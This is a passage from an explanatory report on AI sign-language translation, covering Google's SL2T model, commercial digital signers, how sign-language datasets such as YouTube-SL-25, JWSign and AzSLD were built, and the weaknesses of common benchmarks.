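About a quarter of the data, roughly 25,000 hours, is in ASL. This is about 18 times as much ASL as in YouTube-SL-25. The remaining 75,000 hours cover at least 50 other languages, an average of at most about 1,500 hours each. If every language had that much, each would have about as much data as British Sign Language (BSL) has in its large BBC corpus, far more than most have now.

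The hours are very unlikely to be divided so evenly. If the languages other than ASL had the same shares as in YouTube-SL-25, Indian Sign Language would have more than 8,000 hours and Estonian Sign Language about 40. This is only an illustration, since Google may have collected its data quite differently, but it shows how far the average can be from the figure for any one language.

Google DeepMind's announcement of SL2T does not give the hours of data for each language or name any language other than ASL, so outsiders cannot tell which of the model's 50 or more languages have enough data to be useful. YouTube-SL-25, which SL2T developer Garrett Tanzer co-wrote, did include the hours for each language.

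#### How good is it?

SL2T scored 70 BLEURT on FLEURS-ASL, higher than any previously reported system and higher than the 64.6 that human translators scored. The result was zero-shot, meaning the developers did not train the model on examples from the benchmark.

This does not mean that SL2T understands ASL better than people do, because BLEURT measures how close a translation is to the original English sentence, and a person who understands the signing perfectly may still word it quite differently. Google's figure also comes from one part of the benchmark, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. But SL2T is clearly much better than earlier systems, and its translations of prepared signing of this kind are often good enough to use.

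Google DeepMind published five sample translations, which show SL2T's strengths and weaknesses better than the score does. Two of them, about the Cook Islands and income tax, keep essentially all the information in the original. Another is about a feathered dinosaur that the English sentence calls a bird of prey. In SL2T's translation, the creature "eats grey". According to the company, the model misread the rapid fingerspelling of "prey" and also left out the animal's claws, which the signer had shown with a classifier construction.

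Tense is another weak point. In a sentence about a rugby tournament, "kicked off" became "start", and the rest of the translation stayed in the present. ASL signers often establish the time once and then leave it unmarked, so a model that receives a single sentence may not have the information needed to choose the right tense. Google DeepMind also lists rare signs and passive constructions among the remaining causes of error.

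Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. "Eats grey" is obviously wrong, and a user who reads English well would probably correct it before sending the message. The sentence without the claws still reads as normal English, so a reader who had not seen the signing would have no reason to suspect an omission. A change of tense could be just as hard to spot, and it could matter a great deal in a message about whether someone has taken their medicine.

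The announcement gives a score only for ASL. SL2T may translate some of its other languages well and be nearly useless for others, but there is no published evidence either way.

#### What people can use

SL2T first appeared on Google's Pixel 11 phones. It works in Gboard, Google's on-screen keyboard, so a person can sign wherever they would normally type, such as when searching the web, writing a message or asking Gemini, Google's AI assistant, a question. It also works in Live Transcribe, an app for face-to-face conversation. SL2T accepts both one-handed and two-handed signing, so a person can sign while holding the phone (Yuan, 2026, *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*). On the folding model, the translation also appears on the outer screen for the other person to read.

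Gangwar (2026) reported in *The Pixel 11 Pro Fold can turn sign language into text* that the feature was limited at launch to ASL and to certain countries and regions. On 1 December Google announced support for selected Motorola, Samsung and older Pixel phones, but it has not added more languages. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter to new Pixel, Samsung, and Motorola phones* that a phone needs Android 17 and Gemini Intelligence, a set of AI features that only a handful of recent models have. Android's feature page still specifies "ASL-to-English translations only" and tells users to check the results.

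Google charges nothing extra for the feature, but it requires a recent and often expensive phone. It supports only ASL, so deaf people who sign other languages cannot use it, even if Google trained the model on their language. Google DeepMind says more languages will follow but does not name them or give dates.

Slator's *Google Invites Feedback for SignGemma, a New AI Sign Language Translation Model* (2025) describes SignGemma, an earlier Google model with the same gap between training and use. Google presented it at its developer conference in 2025. As with SL2T, Google designed it to be "massively multilingual", but it worked best from ASL to English. Google intended SignGemma to run entirely on the user's device, whereas SL2T depends on a server.

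To guide the release, Google set up an AI Sign Language Advisory Committee of Deaf organisations and subject experts from around the world. Google and the committee wrote a joint impact report on what the Gboard and Live Transcribe features can do and where they fall short, and Google plans to do the same for later major releases. The main restriction is in the title of Glenn's article for the trade publication Slator, *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'* (2026).

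The uses Google advertises, such as web searches and messages, mostly fit that description. Conversation is harder to classify, because small talk at a pharmacy counter can quickly turn to doses and side effects. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues think AI can never adequately replace a qualified interpreter in medical consultations, legal interviews or immigration hearings.

SL2T translates only what the deaf person signs. The hearing person's reply appears as English text, which is little help to a deaf person who reads English with difficulty. Press coverage can obscure this limit. Schenck, for example, tells readers that their phone can now act as an ASL interpreter whenever they need one, but an interpreter works in both directions. Google DeepMind describes the feature much better by comparing it to dictation. Its testers found signing in ASL faster and more natural than typing in English,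 though the company gives no measurements.

### Products that turn text into signing

The simplest way to translate text into signing is to retrieve recorded clips of individual signs and join them together. Each sign is clear, but the transitions between signs can look unnatural, and a fixed clip cannot easily be changed to point to a person or show how a car moved. Other systems generate a sequence of landmarks from the text and then draw a signer who follows them, or generate the video directly.

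Researchers at Apple and elsewhere use the landmark approach in *Towards AI-Driven Sign Language Generation with Non-Manual Markers*. A large language model turns an English sentence into a plan for the hands, face and body. The system uses this plan to generate a moving skeleton, and a video model turns the skeleton into a realistic ASL signer. The researchers chose this design because they found that existing systems often have poor grammar, lack facial expressions and body language, and produce movement that doesn't look right.

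Companies already sell products of this kind, though in only a few languages.

| Product | Company | Direction | Sign languages | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard and Live Transcribe | Google | Signing to text | American | Available on selected Android phones |
| SignStudio and SignStream | Signapse | Text to signing | British and American | On sale, with German due by the end of the year |
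| AI Digital Signer | G&L Systemhaus | Speech or text to signing | German | Presented in September |

Signapse sells synthetic signing for websites, transport announcements, public screens, events and live streams. Its chat tool turns a typed message into a video of a digital signer. Signapse's *Real-time BSL and ASL Translation for Live Events, Streaming & Broadcast* offers each user 60 seconds of free translation a week and gives the last quarter of 2026 as the launch date for German Sign Language. In late November, Signapse's *AI Sign Language Translator* page still marked German as "Coming Soon".

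Another company may have reached the German market first. Nathans-Kelly (2026), in *G&L CEO Alexander Leschinsky talks AI-powered sign language*, interviewed the head of G&L Systemhaus shortly before the company presented a German digital signer at IBC, a broadcasting trade fair. The company intends it for live streams as well as recorded video. Live use is much harder because the system has to start signing before the speaker finishes the sentence, and nobody can check the result before viewers see it.

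Several years earlier, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV and the technology company Baidu introduced a computer-generated signing presenter for the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. The languages with production systems are thus the same four that have the most video data, although plenty of data does not guarantee a product in both directions. BSL has well over a thousand hours of public video and a commercial digital signer, but Google's phone keyboard does not accept it.

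These products are harder to evaluate than systems that output text. Researchers sometimes run the generated video through a translation model and compare the resulting text with the original sentence. But the text may match even when a deaf viewer would find the signing stilted or when the facial grammar contains an error.

The people who buy the products often cannot judge them either. A railway company or broadcaster may have no staff who sign, and Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues warn in their review that output shaped by the spoken language, or belonging to no particular sign language, can mislead people who don't sign. They have links to the industry themselves. They work at the University of Surrey, and a university press release quotes one of them, Richard Bowden, on a project with Signapse that Google's charitable arm is funding.

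## Why do most sign languages have so little data?

Developers of text translation get most of their data from the web. A program downloads pages, identifies each page's language from its words and spelling, and keeps whatever looks like ordinary prose. No sign language, including ASL, has a commonly used written form, so there is no such text to collect. Linguists and others have invented notation systems for signing, but none has become standard. Glosses don't provide this text either. Müller, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* that glosses are a tool for linguists and that signers generally don't read or write them in everyday life.

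The data therefore has to be video, which is much harder to search than text. Search software relies on the text around a video, such as its title and description, and that text is in a spoken language. A signed video also can't train a translation system unless it has captions that match the signing, and checking the match properly takes a person who knows the sign language. Every sign language loses data at each of these stages, and some lose almost all of it.

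### What happened to 81,623 YouTube videos

The making of YouTube-SL-25 shows how signed videos that are already online can be left out of a dataset. In July 2023, Tanzer and Zhang retrieved public videos that YouTube's software had tagged as being about sign language in general, or about any particular sign language with its own tag. The software could not recognise signing itself, so it was likely to miss videos that never mention sign language. For example, a search by tag would probably miss a recipe in Indonesian Sign Language titled "Fried rice", but would have a good chance of finding the same video if it were titled "Cooking in sign language".

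Next, they kept only videos with manually uploaded captions that covered at least 40% of the video. YouTube generates its automatic captions from speech, and their timing doesn't follow the signing. This step probably removed many of the videos deaf people post for each other, since a creator whose whole audience signs has little reason to write captions. It also favours creators who write the local spoken language well. Both points are inferences, because Tanzer and Zhang give no breakdown by language for this step.

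Captions are even rarer on some other platforms. *Seeing, Signing, and Saying* (Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues, 2025) found that TikTok creators typically put text on the video image instead. This text sometimes translates the signing, but it may equally be a lesson title, an advertisement or the name of a song.

The filters left 81,623 candidate videos, which someone had to review. *YouTube-ASL* (Uthus, Tanzer and Georg, 2023) describes a much more careful review for the earlier American collection.

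| | YouTube-ASL | YouTube-SL-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate videos | 88,002 | 81,623 |
| Reviewers | Three native ASL signers | One hearing, non-native signer |
| Time taken | Several months | Four days |
| Videos kept | 11,093 | 39,197 |
| Share kept | 13% | about 48% |

The two percentages are not directly comparable. YouTube-SL-25 automatically includes all the YouTube-ASL videos, as well as newer videos that Tanzer and Zhang added from accepted channels in 2024. Its candidates had also passed the 40% caption test, which Uthus and colleagues did not use.

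Hiring fluent signers for dozens of languages would have been difficult and expensive, so Tanzer did the whole review instead, over a long weekend. Tanzer has experience in several sign languages, mainly ASL, but many of the checks don't require understanding the signing. For example, if a video has no speech on its soundtrack, its captions almost always follow the signing.

The candidates came from about 18,000 channels, which Tanzer sorted by hours of video and judged from a few random samples each. Tanzer reviewed the first 1,000, down to channels with about an hour of video, then continued to somewhere between the 3,000th and the 6,000th, skipping channels that appeared to be in ASL to give rarer languages a better chance. At least 12,000 small channels got no review, so a language that appears only on those channels would have been left out.

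In the review, Tanzer also rejected videos in some languages far more often than in others. Tanzer accepted a video only if the signer was the main content and the captions were off by no more than a couple of seconds. The vast majority of the Central and South American videos showed live events, with the interpreter in a small window and poorly timed captions. So YouTube-SL-25 has no more than four hours each of Mexican, Chilean and Peruvian sign languages, though it has far more of Brazilian Sign Language.

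The standard was reasonable, since a model can't learn much from video in which the hands are tiny or the captions belong to a different sentence. But it made data for these languages look scarcer than it was. The TUB collection, which accepts interpreted broadcasts, has more than a hundred times as much Peruvian Sign Language. Tanzer and Zhang expect carefully produced signing to be more common in rich countries, so they conclude that future datasets will have to use lower-quality video to cover more of the world.

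Afterwards Tanzer checked a random sample of 100 videos that were not from YouTube-ASL. One clearly didn't belong, one was borderline, and three showed learners whose signing was not a complete translation. That is a low error rate for four days' work, but the check covered only accepted videos, so it could not show how much good video the process had missed.

### Could software do the searching?

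A program that recognised different sign languages could search far more video than one person can, but developers need examples of a language to build a program that recognises it. Tanzer and Zhang tested whether a model trained on YouTube-SL-25 could identify four sign languages, after rebalancing its training data to give the four equal weight. In one test, it identified every ASL clip but only 0.4% of the clips in Swiss French Sign Language, which had two hours in the corpus. Random guessing would have identified about 25%. The model identified 65% of the Swiss Italian Sign Language clips with even less data, so the number of hours is only part of the explanation.

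Yazdani and colleagues automated most of the review with general-purpose models that process both video and text. One model checked that a face was visible and that the person was signing, then extracted any text on the screen. Another checked whether the text matched. The resulting dataset, TikTok-SL-8, has 49 hours of video in eight sign languages for which researchers already had data: American, Australian, British, Chinese, French, German, Italian and Swedish.

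People still had to choose the hashtags and accounts to search, so the software didn't change which languages they looked for. They also had to check its work. One researcher, a hearing, non-native signer, labelled a sample by hand and found that 9% of the American videos the system accepted were unsuitable, compared with 28% of the German ones. Even this check would be hard for a sign language that nobody on the team knows.

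### Annotation takes longer than filming

Even ASL and BSL don't have enough annotators for all their video. The How2Sign team aligned every caption by hand, but for only 79 hours of video. Uthus and colleagues report that annotators for the much larger OpenASL and BOBSL corrected caption timing only in the parts reserved for checking and testing models. Any timing errors in the rest of the data remain.

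Glossing is slower still. After years of work, annotators have completed only 28% of the 140-hour Flemish Sign Language corpus, or about 39 hours, according to *Sign Language Recognition and Translation for Low-Resource Languages*. Glosses from different projects are also hard to combine. Müller and colleagues note that some corpora have separate glosses for variants of a sign that differ only slightly in form and mean the same thing. Another team might use one gloss for all of them.

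This work requires people who know both the sign language and its linguistics. Where little data exists, trained Deaf linguists and annotators are usually scarce too. Azerbaijan Sign Language has roughly 30,000 deaf users, and its AzSLD dataset contains 30,000 samples of single signs but no continuous signing. Single signs are much easier to label because the person recording them already knows which sign to ask for. With gloss-free training, developers wouldn't need glosses, but they would still need sentences in Azerbaijan Sign Language with matching translations.

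### Broadcasters, dictionaries and money

Television has supplied most of the hours of data for several well-covered languages, including British, Chinese and Swiss German sign languages. A national broadcaster can provide this much data only if it regularly employs interpreters, subtitles the same programmes and lets researchers use the recordings.

It is harder to show that a lack of interpreted television explains the shortage elsewhere. The TUB collection's Costa Rican video has interpreting but mostly lacks text. Peruvian broadcasts had plenty of subtitles, yet researchers did not assemble a large collection of them until 2025.

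Religious organisations have filled part of the gap. They want to reach deaf people in many countries and also publish their message as text, so they produce parallel data almost as a by-product, but all of it is on one subject. The Bible translations in AfriSign come from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, and the larger JWSign collection contains similar material. JWSign has 100 hours of Chilean Sign Language, compared with four in YouTube-SL-25.

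Earlier work on dictionaries also helps. Switzerland's online lexicon covers the country's three sign languages and includes signed example sentences, which researchers turned into a translation test. This allowed Tanzer and Zhang to test translation from Swiss French and Swiss Italian sign languages, even though YouTube-SL-25 had only two hours of video for the first and one hour for the second. They did not test translation from Polish Sign Language, which had 137 hours. They found too few suitable benchmarks to evaluate the vast majority of the languages in their corpus.

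Tanzer and Zhang attribute the uneven distribution of video hours to population size, economic development and political factors. They don't test this explanation, and their figures only partly support it. Indonesian Sign Language has slightly less video than Icelandic Sign Language, although its estimated number of users is about twice Iceland's population. National wealth alone doesn't explain the pattern either, since Danish Sign Language has one hour, New Zealand Sign Language four and Norwegian Sign Language eight.

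Pakistani Sign Language has almost twice as many hours as those three together, all from one channel. An organisation that captions its videos can affect the amount of data more than a country's size or wealth. China is probably the clearest case of politics limiting data. YouTube is blocked there, which would explain why YouTube-SL-25 has no Chinese Sign Language.

Market size and research funding probably also matter, but the evidence for both is indirect. Collecting data costs about as much for a small language as for a large one, and a company can expect to sell less with it. That would help explain why digital signers have appeared first in American, British and German sign languages. The low-resource review links Turkey's relatively large datasets to its investment in research, but gives no spending figures. To separate funding from the other causes, researchers would have to compare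 what different countries spent with the data they produced.

Missing language codes seem to be a smaller obstacle. Tanzer and Zhang list no code for Slovenian or Vietnamese sign language, yet the corpus has ten hours of one and three of the other. Titles, descriptions and caption languages were almost always enough to identify the sign language. A shared code would still make it easier to combine these videos with other datasets.

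### Why researchers keep returning to the same test

PHOENIX-2014T, the ten-hour collection of German weather forecasts, is used in far more research than its size would suggest. Müller and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on translation with glosses, and all 14 used the dataset. Twelve worked only on German Sign Language and German.

The dataset is free and has glosses. It also has a fixed split into training and test sentences, so any team can compare its score with earlier ones. Each new paper adds a score to compare against, which gives the next team another reason to use the same test. The Public DGS Corpus has more natural data for German Sign Language, but its licence does not allow computational research without express permission from the University of Hamburg.

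A team that wants to work on Jordanian Sign Language would have to build a dataset first and would then have no earlier scores to beat. This plausibly steers researchers away from such languages. The concentration on PHOENIX-2014T is well documented, but its effect on other languages is an inference, because nobody can count the projects that people decided not to start.

Müller and colleagues called higher scores for gloss translation on the PHOENIX-2014T dataset scientifically "near meaningless". The dataset's interpreters worked live, so they sometimes left out information or followed German grammar. Four years later, *Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026), which tested what scores on PHOENIX-2014T measure, described it as still the most commonly used translation dataset.

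The researchers ran six translation systems on damaged versions of the German videos. With the signer's hands covered, three systems kept at least 80% of their BLEU scores. With both the hands and the face covered, the five gloss-free systems still averaged 7.3 points. When the researchers replaced the visual input with random noise, no system scored above 1.2, so the systems were getting some information from the video. On undamaged video, only 2.5 points separate the best and worst of the six systems, so a gain of a point or two is enough to move a system up the rankings. But such a gain is weak evidence that the system understands signing better.

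Ranum and colleagues also tried a different measure, in which a language model wrote multiple-choice questions about each reference translation and then tried to answer them using only the system's output. On PHOENIX-2014T, the five gloss-free systems scored about the same, while the one system trained with glosses was 9.3 percentage points ahead. This suggests that glosses may help more than Ni and colleagues thought when they attributed most of the advantage to the tests. The comparison included only one glossed system, but if the result holds up, it favours German and Chinese sign languages, which have the only translation benchmarks with glosses.

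New datasets can also have the same gaps as the old ones they are built from. Fang and colleagues converted the YouTube-SL-25 videos into pose landmarks, which made the corpus much easier to use but added no new source video. The balance between languages is still largely the one Tanzer arrived at over a long weekend.

### Is there a vicious cycle?

*Sign Language Recognition and Translation for Low-Resource Languages* is a systematic review of 34 studies from January 2019 to February 2026, selected from 412 records. The reviewers found problems at every stage of the standard approach.

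| Stage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Filming and tracking | Software that works on studio video often fails with phone cameras, hidden hands, jewellery or traditional clothing |
| Extracting features | A network trained first on ASL may focus on details that have no meaning in the new language |
| Following continuous signing | The data has too few examples of how signs blend together and how signers differ |
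| Writing and scoring the translation | Sentence pairs are almost non-existent, and the usual scores penalise correct paraphrases |

The review describes the causes as a cycle. Too little video means too little annotation, so models confuse signs that look alike and don't learn non-manual markers. These models then fail with unfamiliar signers, so nobody can release a usable product and the dataset doesn't grow.

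There is evidence for some of these links. The Azerbaijani signs for "tourist" and "travel" are hard to tell apart from the hands alone, and a model that used only hand landmarks confused them 37% of the time. Adding facial features reduced this to 11%, a clear result but for only one pair of signs. In Tanzania, developers of a school app called Kalimani found that models trained on studio recordings lost 40% of their accuracy in real classrooms.

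The review is much less reliable on how large each problem is. The 34 studies used such different tests that the reviewers could not combine the results statistically, and the review excluded publications in languages other than English. Its reference list has just 17 entries, several of them surveys, so readers cannot tell which 34 studies it covers. Some figures are also doubtful. For example, the review estimates that Turkish Sign Language has 15,000 to 20,000 annotated clips, but the AUTSL dataset alone has more than 38,000.

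The review also offers a formula for the word error rate (WER) of a language with N training samples:

WER ≈ base WER × (1 + α₁e^(−β₁N)) × (1 + α₂e^(−β₂N)) × … × (1 + α₇e^(−β₇N))

Each bracket represents one of seven problems. The α values set each problem's maximum effect, and the β values determine how quickly more data reduces it. The review puts the α values between 2 and 6 but gives no β values. With almost no data, each bracket would be at least 3, and the product of all seven would be at least 2,187. A base error rate of 20% would then exceed 40,000%. Even if each problem only doubled the errors, the result would be 2,560%. The formula expresses the idea that the problems compound, but it can't predict how well a system will work.

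The last link in the review's cycle, that a dataset grows once people have a working product, is also open to question, because the largest public datasets didn't start that way. The BBC was already broadcasting interpreted programmes, and deaf people were posting captioned videos on YouTube, before there was any usable translation system. A sign language can gain hundreds of hours of data without a product if suitable video already exists and someone collects it.

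## How are datasets being built for sign languages that lack them?

Much of the video for poorly covered sign languages comes from organisations that made it for another purpose, such as spreading scripture or teaching vocabulary. Where no such video exists, researchers film signers themselves. More recently, they have also tried using software to search social media for usable clips.

### Bible translations

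Developers of text and speech technology have long used the Bible as a first corpus for languages with little other data. It exists in well over a thousand languages, and its numbered verses make translations easy to match. *JWSign* (Gueuwou, Siake and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to signing, with 2,530 hours of signed Bible verses in 98 sign languages gathered from the Jehovah's Witnesses website.

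Nineteen of the 98 sign languages are African, and together they have about 280 hours. The sign languages of South Africa, Zimbabwe, Malawi, Angola, Zambia, Kenya and Ghana each have more than 15 hours, the threshold that Tanzer and Zhang set for YouTube-SL-25.

The translators are deaf or grew up in Deaf communities. They work in teams, starting from the country's official spoken language, with different people translating, checking and proofreading. A panel of deaf reviewers suggests improvements, and a studio in each country then films the result verse by verse. The Witnesses had already done this work, so the researchers mainly had to write software that lists where each verse starts and ends. Using face-recognition software, they estimate that about 1,500 people sign in the videos. The true number is probably higher, because the software worked less well on Black and Asian signers.

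The figure of 98 languages is correct, but it makes the coverage look better than it is. By January 2023, Jehovah's Witnesses had translated the whole Bible into only American, Brazilian and Mexican sign languages. Only 37 of the 98 languages have at least 15 hours of video. Burundi's sign language has three clips, and those of Cameroon and Mauritius have two each. Counting languages with so little data as supported would be representation washing, although Gueuwou and colleagues do publish the hours for every language.

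Their way of testing models also leaves some languages with little or no training data. They reserved the 1,500 verses that appear in the most sign languages for the final test, and the next 1,500 for checks during development, so that no model is tested on a verse it trained on in another sign language. But when a language has few translated verses, most tend to be these common ones. Greek Sign Language has ten hours of video, but only 102 of its 1,627 clips remain for training, and seven languages have no training clips at all.

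*AfriSign* (Gueuwou, Takyi and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier dataset that pairs English Bible verses with six African sign languages. All of it is now part of JWSign. Its size is uncertain, because Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues give 60 hours while the JWSign paper gives 152 hours and 160 signers. The higher figure is more believable because two researchers worked on both datasets, and the six largest African collections in JWSign with English text total 165 hours.

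#### How well do models trained on it work?

Translation models trained on these datasets work very badly so far. Gueuwou and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 36 sign languages with more than 1,000 training clips, and they call the models "far from usable and reliable". The models averaged 1.89 BLEU and 23.4 BLEURT. The seven African languages with more than 15 hours of data were in a group of 24 that averaged 1.65 BLEU. For a rough sense of scale, human translators scored 13.0 BLEU on a different test, FLEURS-ASL.

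Japanese Sign Language had the highest BLEU score, 7.08, followed by American Sign Language (ASL) with 4.16 and Chinese Sign Language with 3.96. The researchers suggest that the grammar of Japanese Sign Language may be closer to that of spoken Japanese. The scoring method is at least as likely an explanation. Their software divides text into words at spaces and punctuation, but written Japanese has no spaces between words, so its score isn't comparable with the others. On BLEURT, Japanese Sign Language scored 24.0, lower than ASL's 37.5.

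The material is difficult as well as scarce. The average clip lasts 19 seconds, about four times as long as in YouTube-ASL, because many verses are long sentences. The researchers also extracted features from every language's video with a network that an earlier team had tuned on British Sign Language, and that network may have missed details that matter in other sign languages.

#### What a Bible-only vocabulary does

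A model trained only on scripture has no examples of signs for buses, antibiotics or passwords, and it learns to produce biblical phrasing. If a patient signs that a tooth has hurt since Monday, the model might identify the reference to pain but produce a biblical-sounding sentence about suffering. These models write in pieces of words, so they could in principle spell "antibiotic", but nothing in their training connects that word with a sign.

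A test on unseen verses would not reveal the problem, since those verses come from the same book. The signing is also a prepared translation, as in FLEURS-ASL, so even a good score would be little evidence of how well a system handles everyday conversation.

### Dictionaries, lessons and news

Dictionaries cover a much wider range of subjects, usually one word at a time. The signing can be of high quality. In the Icelandic dictionary dataset, for instance, about 85% of the data shows deaf people signing their first language. A few dictionaries also include sentences. SP-10, which draws on the online dictionary Spreadthesign, has 14 hours in ten sign languages, but its sentences are extremely short, such as "How are you?"

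Indian Sign Language datasets have grown considerably with this kind of material. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trace that growth in *First Workshop on Sign Language Processing (WSLP)*. CISLR, which has one dictionary video for most words, came out in 2022. ISLTranslate added 31,000 sentence clips in 2023, and iSign expanded the supply to 118,000 sentences with English translations in 2024. The linguist Andesha Mangla, who helped create iSign, works at a government centre that has also produced an Indian Sign Language dictionary and signed versions of school textbooks.

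News can also provide data for narrower areas, such as fingerspelling. One team at the workshop cut 1,308 fingerspelling clips, about 71 minutes in total, from ISH News broadcasts that show the matching text on screen. A professional interpreter checked 150 of the clips and found that the text matched exactly in 136.

#### The 2025 shared task

A shared task is a competition in which every team gets the same data and the organisers score the entries. Singh and colleagues ran a three-part shared task on Indian Sign Language. For all three parts, they took new clips from public YouTube videos and cleaned them by hand. The results appeared at their workshop in Mumbai in December 2025.

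| Task | Training data | Teams registered | Result in the accepted system paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a signed sentence into English | 118,000 sentence pairs | 33 | No paper |
| Identify a single sign | 4,398 clips | 12 | Correct first guess 54% of the time |
| Decide whether a given word occurs in a signed sentence | 25,432 pairs | 15 | 61.9% correct |

The second of these results is better than it looks, because the system had to choose among 4,361 signs with little more than one training clip for each. It used only pose landmarks, which keeps it fast and avoids storing anyone's face. The right answer was among its first five guesses 78% of the time, which would already be useful in a dictionary where a learner signs a word and picks from a short list.

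Spotting a word inside a sentence went much worse, given that random guessing would be right half the time. This is probably partly because signs blend together in continuous signing.

Translation attracted the most teams, but none of them had a system paper accepted. The best published score on iSign, 8.58 BLEU, comes from a separate paper at the same workshop. Its model adds optical flow, which measures how each part of the picture shifts between frames, to give movement more weight. The score is low compared with scores for German weather forecasts, but iSign has a vocabulary of 40,000 words.

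### Recording signers from scratch

Azerbaijan Sign Language had no dataset for AI until a team at ADA University in Baku made AzSLD, which contains 30,312 videos totalling 65 hours (Alishzade and Hasanov, 2024). Its core is 500 complete sentences with Azerbaijani translations, each signed by 18 to 25 people. *Sign Language Recognition and Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, the review Alishzade co-wrote, wrongly describes the dataset as single signs with no continuous signing.

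Staff in social service centres suggested the sentences, because deaf people often need help communicating there. Members of the Deaf community reviewed and developed them. The sentences cover topics such as directions, dates, shopping and medical questions. The signers sat in front of a white background while one camera filmed them from the front and another from the side, in case a hand hid the mouth or a folded finger. They also labelled the signs in the videos, marking the frames where each starts and ends.

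For the manual alphabet, the team used a much cheaper method, a Telegram bot that shows the handshape for a letter and asks the user to send back a picture or video copying it. More than 200 volunteers, none of them native signers, contributed 10,864 images and 3,587 videos, which native signers then checked. The method works because almost anyone can copy a handshape. The team did not try it for sentences because beginners would make too many mistakes copying them.

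Alishzade and Hasanov report that BP and Azerbaijan's Ministry of Education funded the data collection through a wider project to set up degree programmes at the university, but they don't give the cost. A sign language without such sponsors may have no comparable dataset.

AzSLD's main weakness is repetition. It repeats the same 500 sentences, with only 687 different labels, while PHOENIX-2014T has more than 8,000 sentences in about a sixth as many hours. The repetition helps a model learn how people differ in making a sign, but teaches it little about what else they might say. The team also simplified the sentences. In one published example, the signs come in the same order in all 21 recordings, which makes training easier but suggests that people were following a script.

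Mukushev, Ubingazhibov and colleagues (2022) built the *FluentSigners-50* dataset by having 50 signers of Kazakh-Russian Sign Language film themselves on their own phones and webcams, so backgrounds, lighting and camera angles vary as they would in real use. But the 43,250 videos contain just 173 sentences, an average of five recordings of each sentence per signer.

*A dataset for Moroccan sign language recognition and translation* describes a collaboration with a Deaf association in Ouarzazate. Nine native signers recorded 2,199 clips, mostly of the letters, numbers, days and everyday words taught in first lessons. *A Deep Neural Network Framework for Dynamic Two-Handed Indian Sign Language Recognition* uses 700 videos made by two native signers and four student volunteers.

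Some recent datasets contain only still images. *Bangla Sign Language Word Dataset Image based Sign Recognition* (Rahman, Nadim-ul-Haque and colleagues, 2025) releases 376 photographs of 40 words, about nine per word. For Yemen, *ArYSL* (Mosleh, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) provides 35,900 images from 35 people, but these show only 32 signs.

A dataset can also record something other than the language its name suggests. *Indonesian sign language system (SIBI) dataset* contains 40 sentences, each with seven facial expressions, from ten teachers and ten deaf pupils. SIBI follows Indonesian grammar, so it is a signed code for a spoken language. A system trained on this dataset would handle classroom Indonesian in signed form, and might be of little use to deaf Indonesians who use the natural sign language.

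### Software that searches social media

Recording is slow, but software can find signing that people have already posted. The TikTok pipeline of Yazdani and colleagues kept 4,800 videos in eight sign languages, with an average length of about 37 seconds. British Sign Language has the most, at 15 hours, while Chinese Sign Language has two. JWSign already covered all eight languages, with more hours of each, so the pipeline has not yet helped a language that had no data.

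The software's decisions agreed with a person's for 82% of the American videos in the sample and 75% of the German ones. It accepted some unsuitable videos and rejected 21% of the suitable American ones and 13% of the suitable German ones. When the researchers ran it on German videos that a person had already accepted for YouTube-SL-25, it rejected 14%. Losing good videos matters little for ASL but could be serious for a language with only a few dozen captioned videos online.

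Some of the videos that were kept also lack a translation. Of the 816 American videos, 92 had neither captions nor text that the software could extract.

The team then trained two small translation models on the results. The better one reached 5.59 BLEU on American videos. It also reproduced a 24-word German caption word for word, yet failed on a much simpler one. Since it had only 391 German videos to train on, the most likely explanation is that the same caption, or a close copy, was also in the training data.

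All four published examples appear to come from videos about learning to sign, including a "sign of the day", which suggests that the data is biased toward this subject. One German caption reads roughly "Your name what?", which follows the order of the signs and is closer to a gloss than to a translation. Hashtags such as "Germansignlanguage" probably encourage the bias toward teaching videos, since deaf people who post about football or cooking have less reason to use them.

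### Comparing the routes

| Route | Range of subjects | Who signs | Who controls the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible translation | One book | Trained translators, deaf or raised in Deaf communities | The Jehovah's Witnesses |
| Dictionaries, lessons and news | Wide, but often single words | Teachers, presenters and interpreters, deaf or hearing | The publisher or broadcaster |
| New recordings | Whatever the team chooses, usually a short list | Often native signers working from prompts | The research team, sometimes with a Deaf association |
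| Social media | Potentially anything, but with many lessons | Anyone, including learners | The person who posted it, and the platform |

No method of building datasets yet combines many languages, many subjects and natural signing. JWSign covers by far the most languages but only one subject. Of the datasets described here, those for Indian Sign Language built from news and web video have the broadest vocabulary, but many countries lack a supply of signed video with matching text. For languages without one, new recordings may be the only option, and a few hundred well-chosen sentences could still support a narrow tool for a service desk.

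Most of these datasets start from written sentences, and even native signers may follow the written word order instead of signing naturally. Social media is the only source where people regularly sign first and add the text afterwards. However, the TikTok software checks only whether somebody is signing, not how well, and its developers acknowledge that it sometimes mistakes hearing people for signers.

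Community control is weakest where researchers collect video that already exists. Gueuwou and colleagues share links to the Bible videos, not copies, and believe the website's terms allow this. They asked the Witnesses' legal offices in the United States and Switzerland for explicit permission but had received no reply when they published. They did not contact the 1,500 signers, reasoning that they distribute no video and that nobody could recover a face from a model that only outputs text. This answers the privacy concern but leaves open whether the signers want their work to train translation software.

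The TikTok pipeline also has no step for creators to agree or refuse beforehand. In Azerbaijan, by contrast, every participant consented and Deaf people helped choose the sentences. The team then released AzSLD under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, so the participants have little say over how it is used. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Deaf people in the Indian work mostly helped create and check data and did not share fully in the design.

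The low-resource review describes some stronger arrangements, though its mistake about AzSLD is a reason for caution about its short accounts of other projects. In Kenya, researchers converted their videos into moving skeletons, which protects the signers' identities. A Peruvian project trains deaf people as co-researchers and annotators. In New Zealand, the company Kara Technologies uses motion capture to build a library of more than 10,000 signs, and Deaf signers must review its work for accuracy and cultural fit, including signs for Māori concepts. Such reviewers can stop a bad sign before it reaches users, but this does not by itself give them a say in who may later use the data.

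## Can a model trained on well-covered sign languages help the others?

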